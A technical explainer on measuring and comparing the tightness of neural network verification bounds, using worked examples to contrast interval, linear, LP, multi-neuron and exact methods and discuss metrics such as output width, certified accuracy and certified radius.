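# How to measure and compare the tightness of neural network verification bounds fairly

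## What is a bound on a neural network's output, and when is one bound tighter than another?

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. For instance, an image classifier should give the same label to a photograph and to every copy in which each pixel has changed very slightly. Testing usually can't cover every input because the set is usually infinite. A verifier is a program that instead uses the network's weights to compute a bound, which is a number that the output provably does not cross for any input in the set. If the bound rules out a wrong label, it proves that the classifier behaves as required on the whole set.

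One bound is tighter than another if it is closer to the output's true maximum or minimum. If an output never exceeds 2, one verifier may prove that it is at most 3 and another only that it is at most 4. The bound of 3 is tighter, and it can be used to prove everything that the bound of 4 can, and more. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) divides verifiers into exact ones, which scale badly to large networks, and relaxed ones, which are fast but may fail to certify a robust network. How often a relaxed verifier fails to do so depends on how tight its bounds are.

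### The smallest margin

A verification problem, or instance, consists of a network, an input region and a property. The input region is the set of inputs that the guarantee covers, most often every point within a distance epsilon of one input, where epsilon is called the radius. The property is a statement about the output, such as "the label is 7". The margin is the amount by which the network satisfies the property at one input. For a classifier, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is then positive exactly when the label is right.

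The property holds on the region if m*, the smallest value of the margin m(x) over all inputs x in the region, is positive. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem of finding m*. A typical network alternates weighted sums with an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each ReLU puts a kink in the function, and the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

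A verifier therefore approaches m* from below. A certified bound is a number proved to lie at or below the smallest margin. Attacks approach m* from above. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from many points in the region, moves each one step by step in the direction that lowers the margin, and pushes any point that strays outside back in. The margin at the worst input it finds is the attack bound. Since that input belongs to the region, its margin cannot lie below the minimum, and so

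certified bound ≤ smallest margin ≤ attack bound.

A positive certified bound proves the property. An attack bound of zero or less disproves it, because the search has found a counterexample. If zero lies between the two bounds, the property remains undecided. When two certified bounds are for the same instance, the higher one is tighter.

All this assumes that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never verifies a false property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) states this condition in terms of sets. The computed set of outputs must contain every output the network can produce on the region, but it may also contain others. Most verifiers include extra outputs by design, because they replace the network's exact behaviour with a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains it.

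That excess makes a verifier incomplete, meaning that it may return "unknown" on a true property however long it runs. A complete verifier decides every instance given enough time, but in practice it runs under a time limit. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, that a complete verifier also returns an inconclusive result when time runs out.

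### A network with two inputs

Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The hidden layer comes from *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019). The output in that paper counts the second ReLU twice, but we use the plain sum here to keep the numbers simpler.

The signs of z1 and z2 give four cases. If both are positive, y = z1 + z2 = 2x1. If only z1 is positive, y = x1 + x2, and if only z2 is positive, y = x1 − x2. If neither is positive, y = 0. None of these expressions exceeds 2 on the region, and y equals 2 at the input (1, 1), so the exact maximum is 2. The exact minimum is 0.

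For the property "y is below 3.5", the margin at an input is 3.5 − y, and the smallest margin is 1.5. An attack that stopped at (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1, would give an attack bound of 2.5. If it continued to (1, 1), it would give the true value, 1.5, but the attack would not prove that no smaller margin exists.

### How the main methods bound it

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. In the example, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU ranges over [0, 2] and their sum over [0, 4]. The certified lower bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, which does not prove that the margin is positive. This bound is loose because y can reach 4 only if z1 and z2 both equal 2, which would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at the same time. IBP misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately. Albarghouthi gives a more extreme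 example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] IBP gives [−1, 1].

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs. Suppose a ReLU is unstable, that is, its input has a range [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. The method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Working backwards from the output, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is 0.5z + 1, so

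y ≤ 0.5z1 + 1 + 0.5z2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel. The certified bound on the margin is 0.5, which proves the property. For the lower bound on y, a slope of 0 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 0, and a slope of 1 for both gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≥ −2.

CROWN and DeepPoly are methods of this type. CROWN chooses between slope 0 and slope 1 separately for each neuron. Its successor, alpha-CROWN, optimises the slopes of all neurons together by gradient descent (*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, 2024).

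Linear programming on the triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines. For a ReLU output a with input z, the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the same upper line as before. These form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. A solver optimises over all neurons jointly. In the example the answer is again 3, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both z1 and z2 equal 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes the network layer by layer can give a tighter bound than the best linear program of this sort, a limit they named the convex relaxation barrier.

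Multi-neuron relaxations overcome that limit by constraining several neurons together. Singh and colleagues derive the joint constraint 2a1 + 2a2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2 for this same hidden layer. It implies y ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, and 2 is the exact maximum of y. Such constraints take a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes generating them for only a small selection of neurons.

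Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier another way. They still relaxed one neuron at a time, but related each ReLU to the individual inputs of its weighted sum. Here their inequalities include ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so the two ReLUs again sum to at most 2. Semidefinite relaxations rewrite the ReLUs as quadratic constraints and relax those into a convex problem over matrices. They also capture relations between neurons, but Singh and colleagues reported in 2019 that these relaxations did not scale to the large networks in their experiments.

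Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is exact. It gives every unstable ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on, and the solver searches the combinations. On the example, it returns 2. If the solver runs out of time, it gives only a range that contains the exact value.

Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, bounds each piece with a fast relaxation, discards the pieces it has proved and splits the rest again. Splitting the example at x1 = 0 lowers the linear upper bound from 3 to 8/3 on the right half and to 4/3 on the left. A verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's input, which makes the neuron linear within each piece. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that the neuron then contributes no relaxation error of its own. Splitting on the signs of both neurons'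 inputs produces the four cases above and the exact answer, but n unstable neurons can produce 2^n cases.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | Certified bound on the margin for "y is below 3.5" | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | no |
| Linear propagation, lower slope 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| Linear propagation, lower slope 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
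| Linear program on triangles | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| Two-neuron relaxation | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | yes |
| MILP, or branch and bound run to the end | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | yes |

### When the order is a theorem

Some of the rows could not have come out in a different order. Suppose two methods minimise the same margin, one over a set A and the other over a larger set B that contains A. The minimum over B cannot be higher than the minimum over A, because every point of A was available in B as well. If A also contains everything the network can really do, then

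minimum over B ≤ minimum over A ≤ m*.

The method that uses A dominates the method that uses B, meaning that it never gives a looser bound, whatever the network, radius or property. An experiment comparing their bounds therefore only tests the code. Salman and colleagues found that their full linear program was tighter in every case than an approximation that needs less computation, and they called this result a sanity check.

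For a single ReLU with inputs in [−2, 2], interval propagation allows any output from 0 to 2 at every input, so its region is a rectangle. That rectangle contains both the triangle and the region between the upper line and a lower line of slope 0.

But the shapes depend on the intermediate bounds l and u, and the comparison fails if the two methods obtain them differently. Suppose the example has one more neuron, w = ReLU(y − 3.5). Linear propagation has already established that y ≤ 3, so the new neuron's input is always negative and w = 0. If the triangle linear program uses the interval bounds instead, y lies in [0, 4] and the neuron's input ranges over [−3.5, 0.5]. The neuron then counts as unstable, and its upper line is w ≤ 0.125y. Since y can still reach 3 in the program, the resulting bound is w ≤ 0.375. The stronger relaxation gives a looser bound than the weaker one because its intermediate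 bounds were worse. A claim of dominance therefore has to specify the same intermediate bounds for both methods or come with a proof that covers the difference.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) give such a proof in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They show that interval propagation is the special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat. If CROWN instead uses lines that are at least as tight as the flat ones over the whole range, its final bounds are never looser than those of interval propagation or CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that takes its intermediate bounds from intervals and runs linear propagation only for the last layer. For an unstable ReLU, the only lower line that meets this condition is the zero line, because the line must stay under the ReLU without going below zero, so the theorem covers only lower lines with slope 0.

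A method that dominates another never gives a looser bound, but it may give an equal one. The triangle program dominates linear propagation in the example, yet both give an upper bound of 3. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of tie on their version of the network, where replacing DeepPoly's lines with full triangles left the upper bound at 5, although the true maximum is 4.

### When neither method dominates

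With lower slope 1, linear propagation's region for each ReLU no longer lies inside interval propagation's rectangle. The region contains the point with input −2 and output −2, which the rectangle excludes, and the rectangle contains the point with input 2 and output 0, which the region excludes. For y, linear propagation gives [−2, 3] and interval propagation gives [0, 4], so the linear upper bound is tighter and the linear lower bound is looser.

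Existing methods do use slope 1. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) studies variants of CROWN with the slope fixed at 0 and at 1, and the standard adaptive rule switches between these same two values. Lyu and colleagues explain the rule as an attempt to minimise the area between the lines, and add that a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter bound. In the example, the area over [−2, 2] is 4 for every slope from 0 to 1, half the area of the interval rectangle, yet the lower bound on y falls from 0 to −2 as the two slopes rise. Optimising the slopes, as alpha-CROWN does, would recover the lower bound of 0.

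The same thing happens on a full-scale network. Lyu and colleagues tested a classifier trained with interval bounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. CROWN needed too much memory, so they ran CROWN-IBP with the adaptive rule. The average certified bound on the margin was about −12.0, compared with 2.13 for interval bounds. Replacing the adaptive line with the zero line raised it to 2.15, just above the interval result, as their theorem requires. On normally trained networks, however, they found CROWN several orders of magnitude tighter than interval bounds.

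Most familiar rankings of verifiers are therefore observations about particular networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) notes that strict orders of tightness are rare, and that CROWN-IBP is neither strictly more nor strictly less precise than IBP or DeepPoly, though its precision usually falls between theirs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN from loose to tight, which is a fair summary of those three, but it also calls alpha-CROWN's bounds the tightest among incomplete verifiers. The two-input network is a counterexample to that last claim. No choice of lower slope changes the upper line, so alpha-CROWN's bound stays at 3, while the two-neuron relaxation reaches 2.

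When neither of two methods dominates the other, which one is tighter depends on the measure and the instances. In the earlier example, linear propagation with slope 1 gives y the range [−2, 3] and interval propagation gives [0, 4], so the linear method has the tighter upper bound but the wider range. Counting proofs doesn't give a fixed order either, because only the linear method proves "y is below 3.5" and only the interval method proves "y is above −1". A test set with nine properties of the first kind and one of the second would favor the linear method nine to one, and the opposite mixture would favor the interval method by the same score. The methods tie on "y is below 5", which both prove, and on "y is below 2.5", which is true but which neither proves. A user who only wants to bound y doesn't have to choose between them, because both ranges are sound and y must therefore lie in their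 overlap, [0, 3], which is narrower than either.

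## What does the width of the output bound tell us?

The output bound width is the certified upper limit of an output minus its certified lower limit. It is easy to report for any network because computing it requires no property or threshold. But the width includes the looseness at both ends of the range, and many properties depend on only one end. In the two-input network, linear propagation with lower slope 1 gives a width of 5 and interval propagation gives 4, because the linear method's lower limit is looser, but only the linear method proves "y is below 3.5".

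A narrower range is guaranteed to prove at least as much as a wider one only if it lies inside the wider one. The range [0, 3] from the triangle linear program lies inside both of the others, so it proves everything about y that either of them proves. You can't tell this from the widths 3, 4 and 5 alone. The certified bound on the margin avoids this problem because it measures only the end of the range that matters, but each bound covers only one property.

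### Scores and differences between scores

A classifier has one output per class, and the widths of the output ranges can mislead even when the ranges are exact. Suppose an input x ranges over [−1, 1] and the scores of two classes are 3x + 1 and 3x. The first score is always higher by 1. The exact ranges of the scores are [−2, 4] and [−3, 3], so no verifier could correctly report narrower ones. But a verifier that has only these ranges must allow for the lowest first score occurring with the highest second score, so its certified lower bound on the margin is −2 − 3 = −5. A verifier that bounds the difference directly gets 3x + 1 − 3x = 1, because the 3x terms cancel.

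Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that exact bounds on the score differences are enough to decide robustness. A continuous classifier keeps the correct label on the whole region exactly when, for every other class, the maximum of that class's score minus the correct class's score is below zero. Exact bounds on the individual scores may not be enough, as the example with 3x + 1 and 3x shows.

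Verifiers therefore usually treat the subtraction as part of the network. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a verifier for image classifiers with max-pooling layers, minimises the correct class's score minus the score of each other class in turn. A table of score widths for such a verifier would describe quantities that its proofs don't use.

### Width depends on scale

Multiplying the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by 10 makes every score and every width ten times larger. The labels and verdicts stay the same, since a positive margin stays positive. Widths from two verifiers on the same output are still comparable, because both grow by the same factor. But differences in scale can distort averages over several networks or outputs, and comparisons of widths across networks.

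An earlier paper on training with interval bounds defined tightness as the raw interval width. Mao and colleagues object that this width changes with the scale of the weights, whereas the ratio of the exact width to the interval width does not. The earlier paper also proposed scaling the initial weights so that widths stay constant from layer to layer, but Mao and colleagues show that this does not change the ratio in networks without activation functions.

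Raw width also falls when a network's output varies less. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) trained regression networks with a penalty on the width of the certified range. For a network that predicts the fill levels of two connected tanks, the certified range already matched the range of sampled outputs at a penalty weight of 0.05, and the network explained 99.85 percent of the variance in the data. With a weight of 1, the match was just as good, but the network explained only 86 percent of the variance. They explain that once the range is tight, a stronger penalty can shrink it only by making the function flatter. A comparison by raw width would therefore favor the flatter, less accurate network, even though its bounds are no tighter.

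### What to divide by

The usual remedy is to divide the width by a reference width. The options for the two-input network are shown below. The sampled width of 1.6 represents a search that found outputs between 0 and 1.6, and the baseline is linear propagation with lower slope 0.

| Width divided by | Intervals, [0, 4] | Linear, lower slope 1, [−2, 3] | What the quotient assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
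| Exact width, 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Someone can compute the exact range |
| Width of sampled outputs, 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | The samples come close to both extremes |
| Width from a baseline verifier, 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | The reader knows how loose the baseline is |

On a single instance, the choice of divisor can't change how two verifiers rank, because both widths are divided by the same number. It does change how far from the truth a verifier seems to be, and it can change the ranking when the normalized widths are averaged over many instances.

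The exact width is the best reference, but it usually takes too much computation to find, so Fingerhut and colleagues estimate it from samples. For each input region in their comparison of verifiers, they ran the network on 800 random inputs and on the corners of the region (only two opposite corners if there are more than 12 inputs). The network can produce every sampled output, so the sampled range can't be wider than the exact range. The ratio of the verifier's width to the sampled width is therefore at least as high as the true ratio, which can make the verifier look looser than it is. In the table above, adding the corner (1, 1) would have found the maximum of 2 and removed the error.

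The overstatement matters less for the gap between two verifiers, because the sampled width is in the denominator of both ratios and largely cancels. On the paper's eight-layer networks, the average ratio was 1.053 for interval propagation and 1.002 for alpha-CROWN, so the ranges from interval propagation were about 5 percent wider.

Using a baseline verifier as the reference takes even less computation and needs no samples. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, divided the difference between two verifiers' widths by one of those widths. This quotient doesn't measure how far either bound is from the true range, and a loose baseline makes every verifier compared with it look better. They also divided the change in each limit by the baseline's limit, which is less reliable. If a lower limit improves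 from 1 to 2, this gives +1, but if it improves from −2 to −1, it gives −0.5. A baseline limit near zero can also make the quotient arbitrarily large.

Fingerhut and colleagues add another kind of reference, the best result that their type of network allows. Each of their networks is the difference of two subnetworks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. A verifier can bound each subnetwork exactly by running it at two opposite corners of the region, so all the looseness comes from the subtraction. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| has the exact range [0, 1] for x between 0 and 2. Its certified range is [−2, 2], with a width of 4, when it is written as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0), but writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) narrows that range to [−1, 1], with a width of 2.

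They prove that no network of this type can give an output bound narrower than the function's total variation, which for one input is the sum of all its rises and falls. Here the function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the limit is 2. The second version reaches this limit, but its bound is still twice as wide as the exact range. Anyone claiming that a bound is within half a percent of optimal, as in the paper's abstract, has to say which optimum they mean.

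### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Suppose two verifiers run on two instances whose exact widths are 1 and 100. Verifier A gives widths of 3 and 110, and verifier B gives 1.5 and 150. A's ratios to the exact widths are 3 and 1.1, with an average of 2.05, while both of B's ratios are 1.5, so B looks tighter. If we add up the widths before dividing, A has a ratio of 113/101, or about 1.12, and B has 151.5/101, or 1.5, which makes A look tighter.

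Fingerhut and colleagues average the widths first, separately for each trained network, to keep input regions with a small output range from dominating the result. Regions with a large output range then dominate instead. Mao and colleagues also use a ratio of averages in one of their theorems, and point out that it generally differs from the average of the individual ratios. The ratio of averages fits if the widths share a unit and a large error does more harm than a small one. If every instance should count equally, the average of ratios fits better, though a single exact width near zero can dominate it. If the two calculations favor different bounding methods, the comparison doesn't establish which method is tighter.

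### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest interval that contains the true outputs, divided by the width that interval propagation gives. It equals 1 when the propagated intervals are exact and approaches 0 as they become too wide to be useful.

The definition starts with deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without activation functions. With two weight matrices W1 and W2, and a vector ε that holds the radius for each input, the two half-widths are

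exact: |W2 W1| ε, interval propagation: |W2| |W1| ε,

where the bars replace each entry of a matrix by its absolute value. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. Interval propagation takes absolute values first and loses the cancellation. Without its ReLUs, the two-input network computes z1 + z2 = 2x1. The exact half-width is 2, interval propagation gives 4, and the propagation tightness is 0.5.

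For a two-layer linear network with random initial weights, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden neurons. At 500 hidden neurons it is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially as layers are added.

ReLUs make the exact width hard to compute, so for these networks the definition uses a very small region. In a small enough region around almost any input, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is linear. Local tightness is the same quotient for this linear piece, with the switched-off neurons deleted. It varies with the input. In the two-input network, it is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.2), where both neurons are on, and 1 at (0.2, 0.5), where only one is on.

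Local tightness is an approximation on larger regions. Mao and colleagues checked it against exact MILP results on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.5 percent up to the training radius of 0.05, and 2.2 percent at a radius of 0.1. They say about 1 percent of neurons are unstable in the networks usually studied. The approximation has less support for networks where many more neurons are unstable.

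Propagation tightness describes the network at least as much as the verifier. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the verifier and architecture stayed the same and only the training method changed. Training on PGD attacks gave a tightness of 0.001, training on interval bounds gave 0.803, and SABR, which propagates intervals for only a small part of each region, gave 0.182.

However, higher tightness didn't mean that more images were proved robust. Mao and colleagues certified the networks with MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier much more precise than interval bounds. It proved 57.7 percent of test images robust for the SABR network and 51.3 percent for the network trained on interval bounds. The width of one verifier's bounds is a poor guide to what a stronger verifier can prove.

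### Measurements inside the network

Looseness builds up layer by layer, so a natural and simple way to measure it is by the width of the certified range at each neuron. Verifiers already compute these ranges as intermediate bounds. Bai and colleagues obtain most of them by treating a neuron as if it were the network's output. This would take too long for max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, so they rewrite max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) and bound a − b by subtracting the ranges of a and b. The subtraction ignores any inputs that a and b share, so the ranges at these neurons are wider but faster to compute.

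The width of a neuron's bounds depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the range at that neuron ten times wider. An average width over neurons therefore partly reflects these arbitrary scales, and only relative widths on the same network are very informative.

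Another measure of tightness is the area between the two lines that enclose an activation function. In the two-input network, this area was the same for every lower slope, but the final bound varied. For sigmoid functions, a smaller area can even come with a looser final bound. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a verifier must choose both its upper and its lower line. Zhang and colleagues give an example that applies sigmoids to the same hidden sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The property holds if the final output stays above zero.

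| Choice of lines | Certified output range | Width | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area at each neuron | [−0.079, 6.073] | 6.152 | no |
| Tangents at the two ends of the neuron's range | [0.177, 5.817] | 5.640 | yes |
| Lines optimised for the final output | [0.307, 5.693] | 5.386 | yes |

The smallest-area lines are close to the curve in the middle and farther from it at the ends. At an input of 2, the upper line is at 0.935 and the sigmoid is at 0.881. The tangents enclose a larger area but are exact at the ends, and this network's extreme outputs depend on the ends. The best solution mixes the two kinds of line, so no single rule for individual neurons would have found it.

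Zhang and colleagues then tested how often the final result differs from what such neuron-level rules predict. They took 20 sigmoid networks from public benchmarks, chose 100 random images for each, and computed the average radius that each of three verifiers could certify. VeriNet, which is designed to minimize the area, had the largest average on 13 networks. DeepCert, which uses a different rule for some ranges, had the largest on the other 7. RobustVerifier had the smallest on all 20. The averages for VeriNet and DeepCert differ by at most about 3 percent, and Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether such small differences could be due to chance. The count is therefore good evidence that neither rule is best on every network, but it only weakly supports the claim that VeriNet is better.

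To find what did track the result, they compared neuron widths on two networks with five hidden layers each. On the network where VeriNet certified the larger radius, its ranges were narrower at most neurons in nearly every layer after the first. On the network where DeepCert did better, the pattern reversed. This fits the idea that narrow ranges carried forward through the network matter more than small areas. However, the comparison covers only two networks, and ranges near the output are almost certain to agree with those at the output.

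They built their verifier, NeWise, on this idea. Its upper line must touch the curve at the right end of the neuron's input range and its lower line at the left end, so neither overstates the neuron's output range. They prove that this gives the tightest output ranges possible with one upper and one lower line per neuron if no weight after the first layer is negative and the first-layer weights on each input share a sign. All neurons then reach their maximum at the same corner of the region, and the errors of separate neurons can't cancel. The theorem concerns the ranges of separate class scores, and they derive robustness by comparing those ranges, so the result doesn't cover a verifier that bounds score differences.

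NeWise certified a larger average radius than the three methods it was compared with on all 22 sigmoid networks without negative weights. On the 20 ordinary networks, it had the largest average on all 11 convolutional ones but fell 5 to 12 percent short of both DeepCert and VeriNet on all 9 fully connected ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks come closer to the theorem's condition because their neurons share weights, but they did not test this. The largest gain in average radius on the sigmoid networks is 96 percent. The improvement of up to 251 percent reported in their abstract is, in the paper's results, an increase in the standard deviation of the certified radii across images, which doesn't measure tightness.

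More recent results suggest that it is better to choose the lines that tighten the final bound than to choose them neuron by neuron. Fingerhut and colleagues ran CROWN and its optimising successor, alpha-CROWN, on small networks that mix ReLU and tanh neurons (tanh is another S-shaped function). CROWN's ranges were 7 to 26 percent wider than the sampled ones, depending on the number of layers. Alpha-CROWN's were at most 0.4 percent wider, but took far longer to compute.

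### When width is the right measure

Some users want the output range itself. If a network predicts the fill level of a tank, the guarantee is an interval that contains the prediction, and a wider interval is less useful. Both the lower and upper bounds matter, and there are no competing classes to compare.

Width matters even more in reachability analysis, which determines what states a system can reach over time. The certified range after one step becomes the input region for the next, so looseness in either bound carries into later steps. Fingerhut and colleagues followed their tank system in steps of four seconds. The certified range of their own eight-layer network stayed close to the sampled states. A second network was trained on the same data without their constraints and bounded with zonotopes (sets that keep some linear relations between variables), and its range grew out of control.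 Because the networks differ, the gap between their ranges reflects architecture and training as well as the bounding method.

The ratio of certified to sampled width also depends on what the network predicts. For an eight-layer network that models the tanks, the ratio was 1.08 when the network predicted the next state and 1.37 when it predicted the change of state. A comparison between verifiers should therefore keep the predicted quantity fixed.

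A network with several outputs has several widths, which Fingerhut and colleagues add up. This is reasonable if the outputs share a unit, but otherwise the choice of units can determine which verifier looks tighter. If one verifier gives widths of 1 metre and 3 degrees and another gives 2 metres and 1 degree, the sums are 4 and 3, and the second looks tighter. With centimetres instead of metres, the sums are 103 and 201, and the first looks tighter. Reporting each output's width separately avoids this problem.

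Widths also don't capture relations between outputs. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has the same width in each output as the unit square. If the next step subtracts one output from the other, the result is exactly 0 for the line but can be anything from −1 to 1 for the square. For a verifier that carries such relations forward, the widths after several steps are more informative than those after one. If the task specifies a forbidden state, such as a level above the tank's rim, safety depends only on the upper limit of the level, so the certified bound on the margin is again the number to compare.

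## Should verifiers be compared by certified accuracy at one radius or by certified radius?

Comparisons of verifiers on image classifiers usually report what the bounds prove, as either certified accuracy or certified radius, rather than the bounds themselves. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. Certified radius is the largest radius at which the verifier proves one input robust, and papers usually average it over a test set.

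Rescaling a classifier's last layer changes its output widths but not its verdicts, so it affects neither certified accuracy nor certified radius. The scale of the inputs does matter, because a radius of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1 corresponds to a radius of 25.5 on values between 0 and 255.

### Two readings of one curve

When we plot certified accuracy against radius for one network and one verifier, we count an input as proved at radius r if its certified radius is at least r. A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, because the smaller regions lie inside the larger one. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, gives the same relation for exact radii: the share of inputs on which a network is robust at r equals one minus the share whose exact radius is below r.

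Certified accuracy at one radius is the height of this curve at one point. The mean certified radius is the area under the whole curve, if misclassified inputs count as radius 0. Each of the n test inputs adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 up to its certified radius R, so it adds R/n to the area.

The two-input network shows how the readings differ. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−r, r]. The exact maximum of y is 2r. Linear propagation gives y ≤ x1 + 2r ≤ 3r, and interval propagation gives y ≤ 4r. The property "y is below t" therefore holds for radii below t/2, but linear propagation proves it only for radii below t/3, and interval propagation only for radii below t/4.

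| | Exact | Linear propagation | Interval propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius for "y is below 2.5" | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Radius for "y is below 3.5" | 1.75 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| Radius for "y is below 4.5" | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Radius for "y is below 8" | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Mean radius | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Median radius | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Properties proved at radius 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
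| Properties proved at radius 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Properties proved at radius 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A comparison at radius 1 separates all three methods. At radius 0.5 they tie, and at radius 3 the two incomplete methods tie at zero, although the linear method's radii are a third larger than the other's on every property. The mean radius reflects this difference, but one of the four properties, the one with t = 8, supplies 43 percent of each mean.

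No row of the table can put the methods in the opposite order, because linear propagation never gives the looser bound on these properties. Its curve is therefore never below the interval curve, and its mean and median cannot be lower either.

If neither verifier dominates, the two measures can disagree. Suppose verifier A has certified radii of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four instances, and verifier B has 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3. B has the larger mean certified radius, 1.125 against 1. But at radius 0.8, A proves all four properties and B proves only one. Above radius 1, A proves none, while B still proves one up to radius 3. A is therefore the better choice for a user who needs protection up to 0.8, and B for one who needs it up to 2.

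### What a single radius leaves out

Certified accuracy changes only when a bound crosses zero. At radius 1, replacing interval with linear propagation raises the certified bound on the margin by exactly 1 for each of the four properties, but the number of proved properties rises only from two to three. For "y is below 3.5" the bound rises from −0.5 to 0.5, which proves the property. For "y is below 2.5" it rises from −1.5 to −0.5, which leaves the property unproved. Interval propagation had already proved the properties with t = 4.5 and t = 8.

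A radius that is too large for the verifiers under test can make them all look equally bad. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness that includes a benchmark of more than 20 methods, measured certified accuracy at fixed radii. On its larger networks, complete verifiers were too slow and most incomplete ones too loose, so many of them scored almost 0 percent. These scores can't be used to rank the verifiers, even if some of the bounds came much closer to zero than others.

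Attacks give an upper bound on a sound verifier's certified accuracy, which can't exceed the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that survive the attack. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reported this bound in 2020 alongside the results of their verifiers. They used the first 1,000 MNIST test images and a fully connected network with six layers of 100 neurons, at radius 0.026. DeepPoly verified 160 images, the triangle linear program 201, their fast propagation method 279 and their own linear program 429. Gradient descent from 100 random starts per image found no counterexample for 842 images. At most 842 were therefore provable, and the best of the four methods verified about half of those. Each of the other 413 may be robust, or the attack may have missed its counterexample.

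The same experiments show that results at one radius per network are hard to interpret. The fast propagation method verified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks. On the seventh, a convolutional MNIST network trained for certification, it verified 691 images and the linear program verified 743. But this network also had the largest radius, 0.3, while the other six had radii between 0.008 and 0.12. The reversal could be due to the network or the radius, and separating the two would require results at several radii per network.

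Rankings by certified accuracy also change with the radius in published leaderboards. As of August 2022, the best deterministic result that *SoK* listed for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 was 60.5 percent. That entry was not in the top five at 8/255, where a different method led with 40.06 percent, but it may have been absent only because nobody had published a result for it at that radius. Each leaderboard entry also combines a training method with a verifier, so a high score doesn't show which of the two is responsible for it.

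Papers also disagree about the denominator. Certified accuracy counts misclassified inputs as failures, but some papers leave them out. This choice can change the ranking of networks, but not the ranking of two verifiers on the same network, because the same inputs are misclassified for both. Suppose one network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and a verifier proves 63 of them robust, while another classifies 70 correctly and the verifier proves 56 robust. The first network scores higher over all images (63% to 56%), but the second scores higher over correctly classified images (80% to 70%).

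### Finding a radius by binary search

Most verifiers check whether a property holds at a single given radius. To find a certified radius, a program runs the verifier repeatedly in a binary search. It starts with a radius at which the proof succeeds and a larger one at which it fails, tests the midpoint, and continues with the half in which success turns into failure.

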